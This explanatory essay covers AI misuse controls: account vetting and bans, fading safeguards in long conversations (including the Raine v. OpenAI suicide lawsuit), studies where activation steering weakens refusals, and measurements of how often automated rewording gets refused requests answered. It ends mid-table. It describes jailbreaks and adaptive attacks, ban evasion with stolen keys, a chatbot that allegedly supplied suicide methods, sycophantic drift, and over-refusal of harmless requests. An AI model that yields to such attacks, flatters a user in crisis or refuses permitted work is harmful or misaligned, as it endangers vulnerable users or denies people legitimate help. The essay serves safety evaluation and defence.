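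Providers have therefore begun to vet users. Guru and colleagues describe Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lets people who defend computer systems keep using its models for work that attackers also do. Anthropic wants similar programmes for advanced biology. In two of its cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, and Anthropic's biology classifier let most of the work through, as designed. This work could lead to painkillers or poisons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot both allow the benefits and prevent the harm when it cannot identify the user's intent.

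Vetting can change the odds much more than a claim can. In the earlier example, 900 honest testers and 100 attackers want to test a login page. If a check passes 95% of the honest testers and 5% of the attackers, it admits 855 honest testers and 5 attackers, and the share of attackers falls from 10% to 0.6%.

But verifying a person's identity doesn't establish that they have permission, which also depends on the target and the date. One criminal in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected genuine bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. Those bounties would strengthen an application. The biologists in Anthropic's cases were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that they meant harm. Verifying their names and employers would not have answered the hard question of what their work was for.

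Attackers can also use other people's accounts. A French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that give software access to a paid account, and mixed the traffic with the owners' own. The attacker therefore benefited from any checks the owners had passed. Anthropic reports that criminals have also tried to reach restricted models through trusted-access programmes.

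Monitoring whole accounts helps where single requests look harmless. A Russian buyer used Claude to evade European export controls through a series of price enquiries and tender documents. Each looked routine, but Anthropic identified the pattern and banned the account. When Anthropic suspects resale or use from an unsupported country, it can also require proof of identity, and it bans accounts that don't provide it.

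Some attackers return soon after a ban. Anthropic closed the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported regions covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and had already built a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

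### The cost to users who must apply

In the login-page example, the check wrongly rejects 45 of the 900 honest testers. More may miss out because they never apply. If a third of the 900 decide the forms are not worth the trouble, 570 get access and 330 do not. A consultant at a known firm can document an employer and a client, but a student, a hobbyist or an independent researcher may have neither. Many people in security start out that way, and some of the novices in the Talos logs who could not show authorisation may have been among them.

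Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* describes a July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's main cloud-based model refused to analyse the forensic data, which delayed the response. A verification programme helps in such an emergency only if the defender joined beforehand.

Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* argues that each organisation should be able to choose its own guardrails. This would help defenders, but a provider would still have to decide which organisations to trust with looser settings, and anyone who stole a trusted organisation's account would get those settings too. Biasini told Axios that companies should not trust model guardrails. Asked in IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* whether attackers would always find a way, Biasini said it was tough to see a path forward.

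Users banned by mistake have to appeal. No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost accounts, cites Anthropic's figures for the second half of 2025: 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. About 3% of appeals succeeded, which could mean that Anthropic makes few mistakes or that its reviews miss many of them. Fewer than 4% of bans led to an appeal, so the figures give almost no evidence about whether the rest were mistakes.

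## Long conversations with users in distress

Identity checks and limits on repeated flags target people who hide what they want. They do little for someone who openly tells a chatbot that they want to die and then keeps talking to it for months. This user has no hostile aim, but such a long conversation can put a control in conditions its developers rarely tested. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

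### The dispute in Raine v. OpenAI

On 26 August 2025, the day OpenAI published that statement, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Their son Adam, who was 16, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their law firm, Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT drew Adam away from his family, gave him information about suicide methods and kept the conversation going after he described attempts.

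The lawyers accept that safeguards weaken over long conversations but call this explanation a "distraction". They blame changes to OpenAI's written rules for the model. In the 2022 rules, OpenAI listed self-harm among the kinds of content to refuse. In May 2024 it replaced them with the Model Spec, in which it told the model to let users feel heard, point them to crisis resources and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from the list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care, though it still forbade the model to encourage or enable self-harm. The lawyers add that ChatGPT often gave no warning even in a first exchange, so if they are right, length can't be the whole explanation.

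However, they may read the 2022 rule too broadly. They describe it as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the passage they quote covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. That plausibly includes a request about methods, but not obviously a user saying they feel suicidal.

OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025 by arguing that ChatGPT did not cause the death and had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). He had also told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. To the extent that anything could be called a cause, OpenAI pointed to his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. It cited terms that forbid teenagers to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to use it for self-harm or bypass its protective measures,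 according to Lawler's *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT* (2025). Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", Carrier Management (2025) reports.

These accounts are hard to judge from the extracts each side has chosen. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint quoted selectively from the chats, and said it had filed the transcripts under seal. It later added that the family wanted only part of them to stay sealed. The two sides' central claims could also both be true, since a chat history can contain a hundred referrals to help as well as answers that safeguards should have blocked.

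The case has moved slowly. The Superior Court of California's *Order re Petition for Coordination* (2026) combined it with 11 other suits in February, over the Raine family's opposition, and paused them all until a trial judge took charge. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, the court had not decided at the start of the year whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether the product was defective or whether it caused the death. It appears not to have ruled on these questions by December. Meanwhile, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private suits that the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to join the combined proceeding, and separate suits by eight state attorneys general.

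### Why length makes failure more likely

Long use would raise the risk even if the safeguards never weakened, just as repeated tries help an attacker. If each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsafe, the chance of receiving at least one unsafe answer is 0.2% for someone who sends 20 messages and 26% for someone who sends 3,000. The decline that OpenAI describes also raises the chance per answer as the conversation goes on.

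OpenAI did not explain in its statement why the training degrades, but accumulated context is a plausible cause. A language model writes each reply as a continuation of everything already in the conversation. The system prompt and the first question make up most of that text at the start, but after hundreds of messages they are a small part of it, and much of the rest is the model's own replies. If those were warm and agreeable, another warm and agreeable reply is the most likely continuation, even when the user needs to hear something else. GPT-4o may have been especially prone to this, since OpenAI had acknowledged that the model's answers were often "overly supportive but disingenuous".

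ChatGPT's memory feature carried personal details from one chat to the next, but warning signs carried over less reliably. In August 2025, OpenAI was still researching how to make the model respond appropriately when someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and then started another.

Filters have a different weakness, because many judge each message without considering earlier ones. The family's lawyers allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but never stopped a conversation. Such a filter can also miss a message whose meaning depends on what came before. According to the complaint, the last image he uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk, despite months of related conversation.

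Even a filter that keeps a history has to track the right quantity. By the lawyers' count, flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week in April 2025. They also say his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. If each chat was roughly one message, about 1% of his messages were flagged at both times. This estimate is rough because the months don't match exactly and 300 may have been a peak. But it suggests that a monitor tracking the share of flagged messages could have missed a change that was obvious in the weekly count.

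Attackers sometimes spread a forbidden request over many rounds on purpose, whereas a distressed user can reach the same weak point without planning to.

### What the tests measured

The complaint cites a comparison from OpenAI's GPT-5 System Card, published in August 2025. When testers asked GPT-4o for self-harm instructions in a single prompt, it responded safely 100% of the time. In tests with several rounds of prompts and replies, its score fell to 73.5%. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had tested the model almost entirely on isolated prompts before release.

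Length alone may not explain this large gap. The longer tests could also have contained harder requests, and each extra round gives the model another chance to fail. To isolate the effect of length, a tester would have to send the model the same final message after a short history and after a long one with similar content.

Averages can hide a failure of this size. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is long, and the model fails in 26.5% of the long ones and none of the rest. A random sample of conversations would then show 99.97% safe behaviour. People in long conversations are also more likely to depend on the chatbot, so the average gives very little weight to the users whom a failure could harm most.

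Later results are better but harder to interpret. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives OpenAI's figures for an update to GPT-5. The share of appropriate responses on suicide rose from 77% to 91%, and the company put reliability above 95% in longer, more challenging conversations. The 91% and 95% figures presumably come from different tests, since a model whose safeguards weaken with length should not score higher in long conversations.

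OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that a further update improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harm to others. It gives no starting rates, but a score cannot exceed 100%. If the 50% is a relative gain, the earlier score for suicide and self-harm was therefore at most two-thirds. If it means percentage points, the earlier score was at most 50%. Either way, the model had failed at least a third of the suicide and self-harm tests before the update.

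OpenAI designed the tests to be difficult, so they don't measure how often the model failed in ordinary use. They suggest that the earlier 95% figure depended heavily on which conversations the company chose. All of these numbers come from OpenAI's own evaluations, and the results would be more convincing if outsiders could rerun the tests on a shared set of long conversations.

### Repairs and their costs

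In the May 2026 update, OpenAI trained the model to detect warning signs that build up over a conversation. The update also introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier risks that a separate model writes for use in later chats. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In tests spanning several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

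The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary could make the model treat an ordinary question in a later chat as a sign of danger. To test for side effects, OpenAI compared everyday responses with and without summaries and found no meaningful difference in which ones users preferred. That result is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often the system wrongly treats someone as being at risk.

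Even a low error rate would affect many people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. A detector that was wrong about 1 in 1,000 of them would misjudge more than 900,000 people a week. Showing someone a hotline number they don't need does little harm. Messaging their parents is more serious, so it makes sense to require stronger evidence first.

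Developers could also route a risky conversation to a different model, much as Anthropic redirects requests that its hacking classifier flags. Routing cannot help when the detector fails to flag the conversation. The second model may also receive the same long history, and a sudden change of tone could feel like rejection to a user who has come to trust the first model. Developers would need to test the handover as well as the second model's answers to fresh prompts.

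OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 that let parents limit how a teenager uses ChatGPT. The company says parents also receive safety notifications. The Raines' lawyers object that the controls are optional, do not verify age and do not alert parents when a child discusses suicide. The two accounts conflict unless OpenAI sends alerts only when its system detects acute distress, rather than whenever a child mentions suicide. The lawyers also cite a Washington Post reporter who got past the controls within minutes. OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement from families" but did not say how many had turned the controls on or whether alerts had led to help.

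The Raines want OpenAI to restore a firm refusal rule. Such a rule would be easier to check than an instruction to be careful, and their lawyers point out that ChatGPT already refuses requests for copyrighted books. But ChatGPT would also flatly refuse more people in distress. In September 2025, a group of clinicians proposed a middle option, that ChatGPT should immediately say it isn't human and cannot give the support needed, and direct the person to someone they trust or a crisis line.

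Stricter settings also affect users who are not in distress. In October 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful to many people without such problems. He said the company would relax most of the restrictions because it now had better tools. The family's lawyers dispute that OpenAI had fixed the problem.

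### Whether a foreseeable workaround is misuse

OpenAI's terms turn the benign-use assumption into a rule by having users promise not to bypass safeguards or seek help with self-harm. If a user breaks that promise, the company can argue that responsibility has shifted to them. There is a reasonable case for this, because a chatbot cannot verify what people tell it, and a provider liable for every successful deception would have to refuse many honest questions from novelists, nurses and researchers. A user who deliberately misleads the model has also done something the provider asked them not to do.

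OpenAI makes a related argument in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The Raines' lawyers rely on product liability law, under which a design can be defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in a "reasonably foreseeable" use. On that view, banning a use in the terms does not make it unforeseeable. A company that lets hundreds of millions of people talk to its product for hours a day should expect long conversations and some suicidal users. OpenAI's statement that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards weaken supports this argument. But the company did not say when it learned this, and it published the statement four months after Adam's death, so it is unclear what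 it knew while he was using ChatGPT.

Courts have given little guidance so far. In May 2025, a federal court let design-defect and failure-to-warn claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about another company's chatbot. According to Mondaq, the court did not decide whether the chatbot was a "product", and the parties settled before a decision on the merits.

The misuse defence seems strongest when a user hides the danger and the provider has no other sign of it, and much weaker when the user has stated the danger plainly and the provider's own system has flagged it many times. The family alleges that this second situation happened and that ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was 16. If the transcripts support these claims, OpenAI would have had evidence that he was a minor in distress, whatever terms he had agreed to. If they show that he repeatedly misled the model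 to get past refusals, OpenAI's case is stronger, though a court could still find that the company should have expected a teenager in crisis to do so.

According to Bernard and Hendrix, the state attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, and they point out in their complaints that some guardrails are easy to circumvent. A provider that advertises its safeguards to parents is therefore in a difficult position if it later blames a teenager for getting past them.

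## Activation steering tuned on harmless requests

Models often refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Researchers call this over-refusal, and like caution about mental health, it can make models less useful to ordinary users. Developers can reduce it without retraining the model by using activation steering. They will probably tune the steering vector on harmless requests, since those are the ones the model should answer. Several research teams have measured how such steering affects models' responses to harmful requests.

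### How to make and apply a steering vector

A steering vector is usually the difference between two averages. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, wanted models to answer in JSON, a format that other programs can read. They took 400 requests, wrote each one with and without an instruction to use JSON, and recorded the model's activations at the last token. If $P$ is the set of prompts with the instruction, $N$ the set without it and $h(x)$ the activations for prompt $x$, the vector is

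$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x).$$

The topics are the same in both sets, so they mostly cancel out, leaving roughly the direction in which the activations move when the model is about to write JSON.

During use, the developer's software adds the vector to the activations at one or more layers:

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Unlike a linear probe, steering changes the activations, so every later layer works with the changed values. The sign of $\alpha$ matters as well. If $v$ points towards refusal, a positive $\alpha$ makes the model refuse more and a negative one makes it comply more, as *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) sets out. In the simplest version, the software adds the same vector to every message, including harmful ones that the developer did not have in mind when choosing it.

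### A refusal score and a constant shift

Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal score is above 0. In the simplest case the score measures how far the activations point in some direction $w$, so that $s(h) = w^{\top}h - b$ for a constant $b$. Steering then gives

$$s(h') = s(h) + \alpha\, w^{\top} v .$$

The last term does not depend on the request, so every score moves by the same amount. Here is what happens if steering subtracts 0.8:

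| Request | Score before | Score after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, asked directly | 2.0 | 1.2 | Still refused |
| Harmful, disguised | 0.6 | -0.2 | Answered |
| Harmless, but sounds dangerous | 0.5 | -0.3 | Answered, as intended |

The damage from steering appears only on disguised harmful requests, so a developer who tests the steered model on harmless requests and direct harmful ones will miss it.

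Tuning can make this worse. If the tests contain only direct harmful requests, any shift smaller than 2.0 will pass. Larger shifts get the model to answer more of the harmless requests, so the developer has a reason to choose a large one. A shift between 0.5 and 0.6 would give the right result for all three requests in the table, but across thousands of real requests, the scores of harmless requests and disguised harmful ones probably overlap. If they do, no single shift can separate them.

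Even a test that detects the damage may make it look trivial. Suppose that before steering, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, around 2.0 for direct requests and 0.6 for disguised ones. Steering then raises the share of direct requests the model answers from about 1 in 30,000 to 0.8%, and the share of disguised ones from 12% to 66%. Somebody who tried 100 direct requests after steering would probably see the model answer at most one.

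### Three tests of what steering leaves alone

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, found much the same pattern in real models. They ask whether steering changes only the property that the developer wants to change, which they call specificity, and they test it in three ways:

- General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and its unrelated skills, such as solving maths problems.
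- Control specificity means that it keeps behaviour closely related to the target. A model steered to refuse fewer harmless requests should still refuse harmful ones.
- Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also survives unusual prompts, such as a harmful request with a jailbreak in front of it.

Of 12 earlier papers on steering that they compared, only two had tested control specificity even in part, and none had tested robust specificity.

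Their main experiment steered four open models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, to reduce over-refusal. They tried five methods of making the steering vector and gave each method examples of harmful requests with refusals, to preserve the model's safety as far as possible. To test attacks, they put each of 25 known jailbreaks in front of each of 100 harmful requests, making 2,500 prompts. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged the answers, and a safety score of 1 means it found no harm. The results for the difference-of-averages method were as follows.

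| Model | Harmless requests that sound dangerous: share answered | Direct harmful requests: safety score | Harmful requests with a jailbreak: safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 92% | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84% → 94% | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 100% | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 81% | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

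On direct harmful requests, only the drop for Llama-3.2-3B was statistically significant. Under jailbreaks, the safety score fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. Partial orthogonalisation, which sets the steering vector at right angles to a direction for genuine refusal, also lowered the score, but its losses were mostly smaller, between 0.09 and 0.25.

To find out why, Goyal and Daumé plotted the activations in one layer of the Qwen model. Harmful requests that used a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than direct harmful requests did. This matches the refusal-score example, where the disguised request starts just above the threshold. The plot covers only that layer and reduces thousands of dimensions to two, so it supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

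The problem also appeared beyond refusals, when models were steered to rely on a user's document that contradicted what they had learned in training. The steered models followed relevant documents better, but irrelevant text misled them more easily.

These tests may understate the danger because they used a fixed sample of 25 jailbreaks not adapted to the steered models. An adaptive attacker would probably do better. Adding jailbreaks to the tuning data might help, though Goyal and Daumé warn that the benefit may not extend to new attacks.

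### Vectors built only from harmless data

Xiong and colleagues used adaptive attacks. In their threat model, the developer controls the steering and the attacker has only black-box access. Besides the JSON vector, they built a compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a short refusal and a short willing reply. They computed this vector with a related statistical method instead of subtracting averages. They tested both vectors on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it.

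The compliance vector cut the refusal rate on harmless prompts from 9% to 6% on Llama-2, from 2% to 0% on Llama-3 and from 18% to 1% on Gemma. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON answers by 6 to 13 percentage points.

Many direct harmful requests also got through, unlike in the refusal-score example. On HarmBench, a set of 400 such requests, the compliance vector raised the share that Llama-3 answered harmfully from 2% to 38.5%. The benefit was two fewer refusals per 100 harmless prompts, which looks far too small to justify that increase. Even the JSON vector, which has no obvious connection with safety, raised Llama-2's share from 0% to 11.5%.

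The shift was large enough to push the refusal scores of many direct requests below 0. The tuning probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. Goyal and Daumé chose a strength that kept the model refusing harmful requests. Xiong and colleagues looked for one that gave good answers and few refusals, but they measured refusals on SorryBench, a set of harmful questions. A careful developer would not do that, so the figures for the compliance vector may be too high. The JSON vector is cleaner evidence because a formula set its strength without using refusals.

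The measured size of the effect also depends on which automatic judge scores the answers. Compliance steering lowered Llama-3's refusal rate on SorryBench questions from 25% to 11% according to one judge, and from 86% to 30% according to another. The two judges also give very different estimates of how safe the model was before steering.

Steering also made the adaptive attacks more successful. CoP, a program that keeps rewriting a harmful request in response to the model's answers, succeeded on 77% of requests against unsteered Llama-2, 89% with the JSON vector, and 95% with the compliance vector. Two other automated attacks also did better against the steered model, but Xiong and colleagues ran these on only 50 requests. The JSON vector's smallest effect, a rise from 10% to 14%, amounts to two requests and could easily be chance.

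A formatting vector can weaken refusals because whether a model refuses usually depends on its first few words, and both vectors changed the probabilities of those words the most. A refusal tends to open with an apology, whereas a JSON answer opens with a bracket. Once a response has begun without an apology, the most likely continuation is an answer.

Adding refusals to the data used to build the vector is an easy partial fix. Xiong and colleagues built another vector from 50 harmless prompts with willing replies and 50 harmful prompts with refusals. Llama-3 answered 5% of direct harmful requests with this mixed vector and 36% with the pure compliance vector. Under the CoP attack, it answered 76% with the mixed vector, 93% with the compliance vector and 73% with no steering. It refused 1% of harmless prompts with the mixed vector, compared with 2% without steering. These results are encouraging,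 but the test covered only one model, and Goyal and Daumé's vectors failed under jailbreaks even though they were also built using harmful examples.

### Random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, applied each of 1,000 random steering directions to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B while sending 100 direct harmful requests. Without steering, the models complied with none of the requests. Random steering raised harmful compliance to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the prompt. The average was 4.6% for Llama and 3.8% for Qwen.

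The vectors were large, between half and three-quarters of the average length of the activations they changed, but Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than 1%. A developer who tested only general ability would have approved most of these vectors.

Developers do not normally steer in random directions, so Korznikov and colleagues also tested 1,000 directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into interpretable features. These also averaged 4.6% on Llama. Of these features, 817 led to a harmful answer to at least one of the 100 requests, and the worst did so for 35. Some of the most damaging features represented innocuous ideas, such as brand identity or giving a list of options. When the researchers strengthened the brand-identity feature through a public steering service at its default settings, Llama complied with requests it would normally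 refuse.

The requests that got through varied from one feature to another, so a short safety test gives little assurance. If a feature causes failures on 5 of 100 requests, a tester who tries 20 of the 100 at random has a 32% chance of missing all five.

The refusal-score example does not explain these results well. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large are almost always close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. A random vector three-quarters as long as the activation would move it along a given refusal direction by only about 1% of the activation's length. Korznikov and colleagues also found almost no overlap between the harmful features and a known refusal direction. They suggest that steering disturbs the early and middle layers, where the model computes whether to refuse. Steering late layers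 did much less damage, which fits this explanation but is not direct evidence for it.

### Overlap with refusal, and a way to remove the damage

Overlap seems to matter much more for vectors that represent a trait. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested traits such as sycophancy and self-awareness on six models. They built a refusal direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless prompts from those for harmful ones, then measured its cosine similarity with each steering vector. In five of the models, this similarity explained at least 85% of the variation in how steering changed the success of a simple jailbreak, but it explained almost none in the smallest, Qwen 3B. Attacks became easier when vectors pointed away from refusal and harder when they pointed towards it. The effect was stronger in the larger Qwen models,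 but the largest had 32 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue up to commercial systems.

If overlap with this direction were the whole cause, subtracting it from the steering vector would repair the damage. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tried that and found that it helped only modestly. They then let an optimiser search for a better direction $r$ of length 1 to remove:

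$$v^{*} = v - (r^{\top}v)\,r .$$

The search is meant to restore refusals of harmful prompts without losing the steering's intended effect or increasing false refusals. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that succeeded across three steered traits and seven attack conditions, including three attacks not used in the search.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
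|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The repaired vectors kept between 88% and 113% of the original steering effect on average. Compared with the original vector, false refusals hardly changed on ordinary prompts but rose by up to 4.2 percentage points on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. When Li and Kasneci dropped both constraints in a test on Llama, attack success fell slightly further, but false refusals rose by 50 points.

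This is the best repair so far, but its reported attack success rates are averages, and the worst combination of trait and attack still succeeded 29.5% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B. The main tests also covered traits other than refusal (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness). The harmful part of a vector may be much harder to separate from the useful part when the vector's whole purpose is to reduce refusals.

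### Steering towards refusal

Steering can also protect a model. In the refusal-score example, adding 0.8 instead of subtracting it would raise the disguised request's score from 0.6 to 1.4. It would also raise a harmless question's score from, say, -0.5 to 0.3, so the model would start refusing that question.

Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce that loss of helpfulness on Llama-2-chat-7B in *Steering Without Side Effects*. Their method, KL-then-steer, first trains the model so that steering hardly changes its answers to harmless requests. The training measures this change with KL divergence, which is how far apart two probability distributions are. The developer then steers the trained model towards harmlessness during use. Steering still affects jailbreaks strongly because they look unlike the training requests. The best version prevented 44% of the jailbreaks that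 worked on the original model, while its score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness in conversation, fell by 1.5%.

More than half of those jailbreaks still worked, and Stickland and colleagues said that steering would not bring dangerous compliance close to zero. They also proposed steering only the prompts that a classifier flags as suspicious. This would spare most ordinary users, but anyone wrongly flagged would still get the steered model. The method requires some retraining, so it is not purely a runtime control, though the developer can change the vector later without training again.

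Results from 2026 are mixed. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded much less often as steering grew stronger, while usefulness stayed stable. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) found a weaker effect. Adding a refusal direction raised a Gemma model's refusal rate on jailbreaks from 7% to about 34%.

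*CounterSteer* (2026) applies steering to indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. On GLM-4.5-Air, a capable model, a competing filter stopped all 180 attacks but cut the model's usefulness on harmless tasks by 42%. Steering let more attacks through but preserved that usefulness. The filter did better than steering on the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, which solved only about a quarter of the harmless tasks to begin with, so false alarms had little usefulness to reduce.

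Attack success alone is a poor guide to whether a vector is safe. Li and colleagues found that steering models towards anti-LGBTQ views, which is harmful in itself, tended to make them more resistant to jailbreaks. *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark that measures several kinds of behaviour, found large side effects with every steering method it covered. Steering against hallucination, for example, moved one model's political views 21% to the right and another's 19% to the left.

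An attacker who gets control of the steering could also reverse the sign of a protective vector, which may make the model less safe. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) therefore recommends separate safeguards that check the model's output.

### Whether a prompt can imitate steering

Even if steering can make a model answer harmful requests, almost surely no prompt can put the unsteered model into exactly the same internal state. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved this in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, where "non-surjective" means that some internal states correspond to no prompt.

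The proof compares a steered prompt $s$ with any candidate prompt $s'$. Let $\Theta$ be the model's weights, and define

$$g(\Theta) = \left\lVert\, h_{s'}(\Theta) - \big(h_{s}(\Theta) + \alpha\, v(\Theta)\big) \right\rVert^{2}.$$

This is zero only if the two states match exactly. For many common model designs, $g$ is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which $g$ is not zero. Weights that start from ordinary random values therefore produce a match with probability 0, and training for a finite number of steps keeps that probability at 0. Only finitely many prompts fit in a model's input, so the probability that any of them produces a match is also 0. A vector designed to force a match at one token almost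 surely fails to produce one at the next.

They also tested three models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer, using an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations. The algorithm recovered the original prompts from normal activations, but when given steered activations, it failed to find a match even for the first token.

The proof concerns only exact matches, and it does not establish how far a steered state lies from the nearest state that a prompt can produce. Similarly, a number picked at random between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction, yet there are fractions as close to it as anyone likes. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches for future work, and their theorem does not cover quantisation, the rounding of a model's numbers to save memory.

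Attackers also want an answer, regardless of which internal state produces it. Mishra and colleagues demonstrate this with a simple attack that exploits how much a response depends on its opening word. Llama-3-8B complied with 4% of harmful requests without intervention, 93% under this attack and 99% under steering. A version trained further to resist internal disturbances complied with none under the same attack but 91% under steering. Success with steering is therefore weak evidence about what a user can achieve with prompts, and developers need to test the two separately.

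The theorem is reassuring about an unsteered model whose users can only type. It offers no protection once the developer adds a steering vector, because every user already talks to the steered model and doesn't need to imitate steering. Xiong and colleagues recommend that developers treat a steering vector like a software patch and test the steered model with attacks before release, then again whenever they change the vector, its strength or the layers where they apply it.

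## Rewording a refused request until it is answered

Users who can only type cannot edit a model's activations, but they can reword a refused request and try again. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this works when an automated attacker does the rewording. They study political censorship and wanted to know whether a model's refusal withholds help or only makes it harder to get. They define a model's porosity as the share of refused requests that the attacker can still get answered.

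### Measuring porosity

The test used 144 requests for help with authoritarian projects, such as manipulating an election, censoring the press or staging a coup. Each model first received every request as written. If it refused, a program sent altered versions meant to ask for the same thing, and used the responses to decide what to try next. Another language model scored each answer from 1 to 10 against the original request, and only a 10 counted as success. The program stopped at its first success or after 64 attempts.

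Let $Z_i$ be 1 if the model refused request $i$ when first asked, and $A_i$ be 1 if the program then got a full answer within its budget. Porosity is

$$\frac{\sum_i Z_i A_i}{\sum_i Z_i}.$$

This is a lower bound as long as the scoring model does not mistake useless answers for full ones, because a larger budget could only add successes. Porosity also measures what a determined attacker could obtain. Most people would give up long before the 64th attempt, and the program made changes that go well beyond plain rewording. Liu and colleagues therefore call the results a stress test rather than an estimate of what real users would obtain.

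Every model and language faced the same program, scoring model and budget, so differences in porosity cannot come from unequal effort by attackers. They could still arise if the program suits some models or languages better than others.

Porosity is also hard to compare between models because it covers only the requests each model refused. Suppose two models receive the same 100 requests, of which 60 are borderline and 40 are clearly harmful. The strict model refuses all 100, and the program recovers the 60 borderline answers and 4 of the harmful ones. The lenient model answers the 60 borderline requests straight away, and the program recovers 4 of the other 40. The attacker gets 64 answers from either model, but porosity is 64% for the strict model and 10% for the lenient one.

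### Eight models in three languages

Liu and colleagues tested ten models and reported porosity separately for eight. The second column below shows how often each model refused when first asked, based on a related set of 58 political requests in English.

| Model | Refused when first asked | Porosity, English | Porosity, Chinese | Porosity, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60% | 81% | 91% | 74% |
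| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 64% | 60% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88% | 8% | 32% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 21% | 16% | 38% | 35% |
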